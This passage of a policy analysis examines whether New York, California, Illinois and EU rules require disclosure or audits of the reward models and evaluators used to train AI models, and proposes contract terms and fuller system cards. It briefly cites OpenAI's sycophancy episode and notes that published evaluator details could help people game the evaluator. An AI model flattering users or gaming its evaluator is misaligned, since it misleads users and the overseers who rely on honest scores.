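Neither New York nor California requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Earlier drafts of New York's RAISE Act did, but the final version dropped the requirement (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The amended text requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but its transparency requirements don't mention reward models, judges or training data (New York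 State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). California's SB 53 probably doesn't mention them either, since the amendments brought the RAISE Act closer to it, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) comes closest to covering evaluators. It's voluntary, and its safety chapter concerns only the most advanced general-purpose models. A company that signs must give the EU's AI Office a report on each such model. The report describes the training method and data at a high level. It also describes how the model has been used, including "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models".

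Under that wording, if a company uses model A to grade model B during training, A's report should mention it. B's report has to describe B's training method, but only at a high level, so it might not identify A. A small reward model that the company never sells would have no report of its own.

Outside evaluators can get much more access under the code than the state laws guarantee. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarizes the relevant appendix, which lists activations, gradients and "relevant training data" as examples of what evaluators might receive. Preference comparisons could well count as relevant training data. But a company can skip the outside evaluation if an already assessed model is comparably safe, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. According to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code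 of Practice*, the Commission's own powers to request information and access to models took effect on August 2, 2026.

Developers could voluntarily close part of the gap in their system cards, the documents they publish about new models. Illinois and New York let developers put their required disclosures in a system card, but the required disclosures cover things like release dates, intended uses and summaries of risk assessments. A more useful card would list every reward signal, what it was meant to measure, what information it received and how much weight it had. OpenAI's accounts of the sycophancy and goblin episodes left out the weights. Publishing every detail could help people game the evaluator, which is a reason to give exact weights and scores only to auditors.

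The insurer's customers would have to rely on a contract instead, because the Illinois audits concern catastrophic risks and the European code covers only the most advanced models. A company buying the summarizer could require the insurer to keep the starting model, every evaluator, the preference comparisons (including discarded ones) and the training logs for as long as anyone uses the summarizer. Storage would cost the insurer little, and an auditor can't recreate a deleted reward model. The company could also require a scoring service for its auditor.
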